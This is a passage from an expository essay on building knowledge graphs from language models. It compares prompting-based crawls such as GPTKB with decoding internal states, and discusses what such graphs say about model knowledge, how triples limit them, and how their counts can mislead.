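Suppose we want the part of the graph around Russia. A crawl would prompt the model for facts about Russia and might get the triple (Russia, capital, Moscow), then add Moscow to the queue. The entity lens, which reads the model's internal representations, gives associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" but not their relations to Russia. "Kremlin" could mean a building in Russia or its government. To get a triple, a researcher would also have to apply the map for a specific relation, such as capitals.

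| | Asking | Decoding hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Which Russia? | A description in the prompt can specify it | Depends on what the state represents |
| Relation | The model names it | The researcher supplies it |
| Object | A full name | Usually one token |
| Coverage | Whatever the model chooses to list | Only relations with a working map |
| Repetition | The list of facts varies between runs | Same result for the same state and map, but the state depends on the prompt |
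| Link to the model's answers | The triple is itself an answer, to one wording | An edit can test whether the state controls the answer |

Asking does better on the first four rows of the table and decoding does better on the last two, which suggests combining them. Researchers could use a crawl to find candidate entities and relations, then use activation patching to test a sample of the triples in an open model. This would show whether the model uses the same internal information to produce a triple and to answer ordinary questions.

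### Is the graph the model's knowledge or a new text?

A crawled graph is in one sense a very long text that the model generates on request, so the request influences what it contains. In their prompt, Giordano and Razniewski suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so the number of facts partly reflects the instructions. Language also affects the number. When Giordano and colleagues asked Gemma 4 26B about San Francisco, it produced about 64,000 facts in Spanish and 51,000 in English. In version 2.0, GPT-5 mini determines which entities are the same, so the graph's structure doesn't come entirely from GPT-5.1.

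But the crawl gives the model no source to copy from, so the many correct details must come from its weights. Dates of death in the graph also become rare from June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data reportedly ends. This would be hard to explain if the model were only inventing plausible triples.

The answer depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Cohen and colleagues treat any statement the model outputs as its belief, and a true belief as knowledge, so a crawl reads out beliefs directly. But a belief should be more stable than a single statement, and the model doesn't always output the same statement again. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares philosophical definitions of knowledge with language researchers' use of the word, and finds gaps and inconsistencies in that use.

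Giordano and colleagues call the output of a crawl a lower bound on what the model holds. They are right that a crawl misses some facts the model holds. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that the correct answer was often among a model's most probable tokens even when the model answered "unsure". But a graph also contains invented facts and duplicates, so its total size isn't a lower bound on the number of facts the model holds.

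A correct and specific triple is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, but a missing one is only weak evidence that they don't. A false triple could be either a stable error or a guess. Repeating the question in several wordings would help distinguish the two. Cohen and colleagues did this on a small scale, but the larger crawls did not.

### Is a graph the right form?

A plain list of triples can't show that a model's knowledge of a fact is partial. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2025) distinguishes five states of knowledge by how consistent and how correct a model's answers are. A graph could record some of this by attaching a number to each triple, such as the share of runs or question wordings that produce it. It could also store each direction of a relation separately, so that a marriage the model gives only when asked about one of the spouses would appear as a one-way link. But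 if the answer depends on the exact wording, the graph would also have to store the wordings, which would make it more like a record of questions and answers.

Triples also suit some facts better than others. The distance between two cities involves three things, but a triple links only two, so in version 2.0 the model produced the relation distanceToDresden for the triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75 km). This partly explains why the graph has more than 200,000 relations. Functions are even harder to represent, because a model that can add has no finite list of sums, and a graph would need a rule instead of triples.

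The main advantage of a graph over separate answers is that people can search it and count its contents. *Epistemic Twins* proposes using such graphs to study a model's knowledge as a whole. *Beyond Questions* (2026) argues for judging models on the statements they produce in response to open requests, because fixed questions miss everything they don't cover.

Such counts can mislead, though. Ghosh and colleagues found 1.16 statements that someone is female for every statement that someone is male in GPTKB v1.5, and they marked ChatGPT's statement that it knows more males as false. But the graph records a gender for only about 22% of the people in it, so the ratio may reflect when the model mentions gender. In version 2.0, males outnumber females, about 70,000 to 34,000. The two graphs come from different models and procedures, so the counts alone can't show whether the models contain facts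 about different people or only describe them differently.
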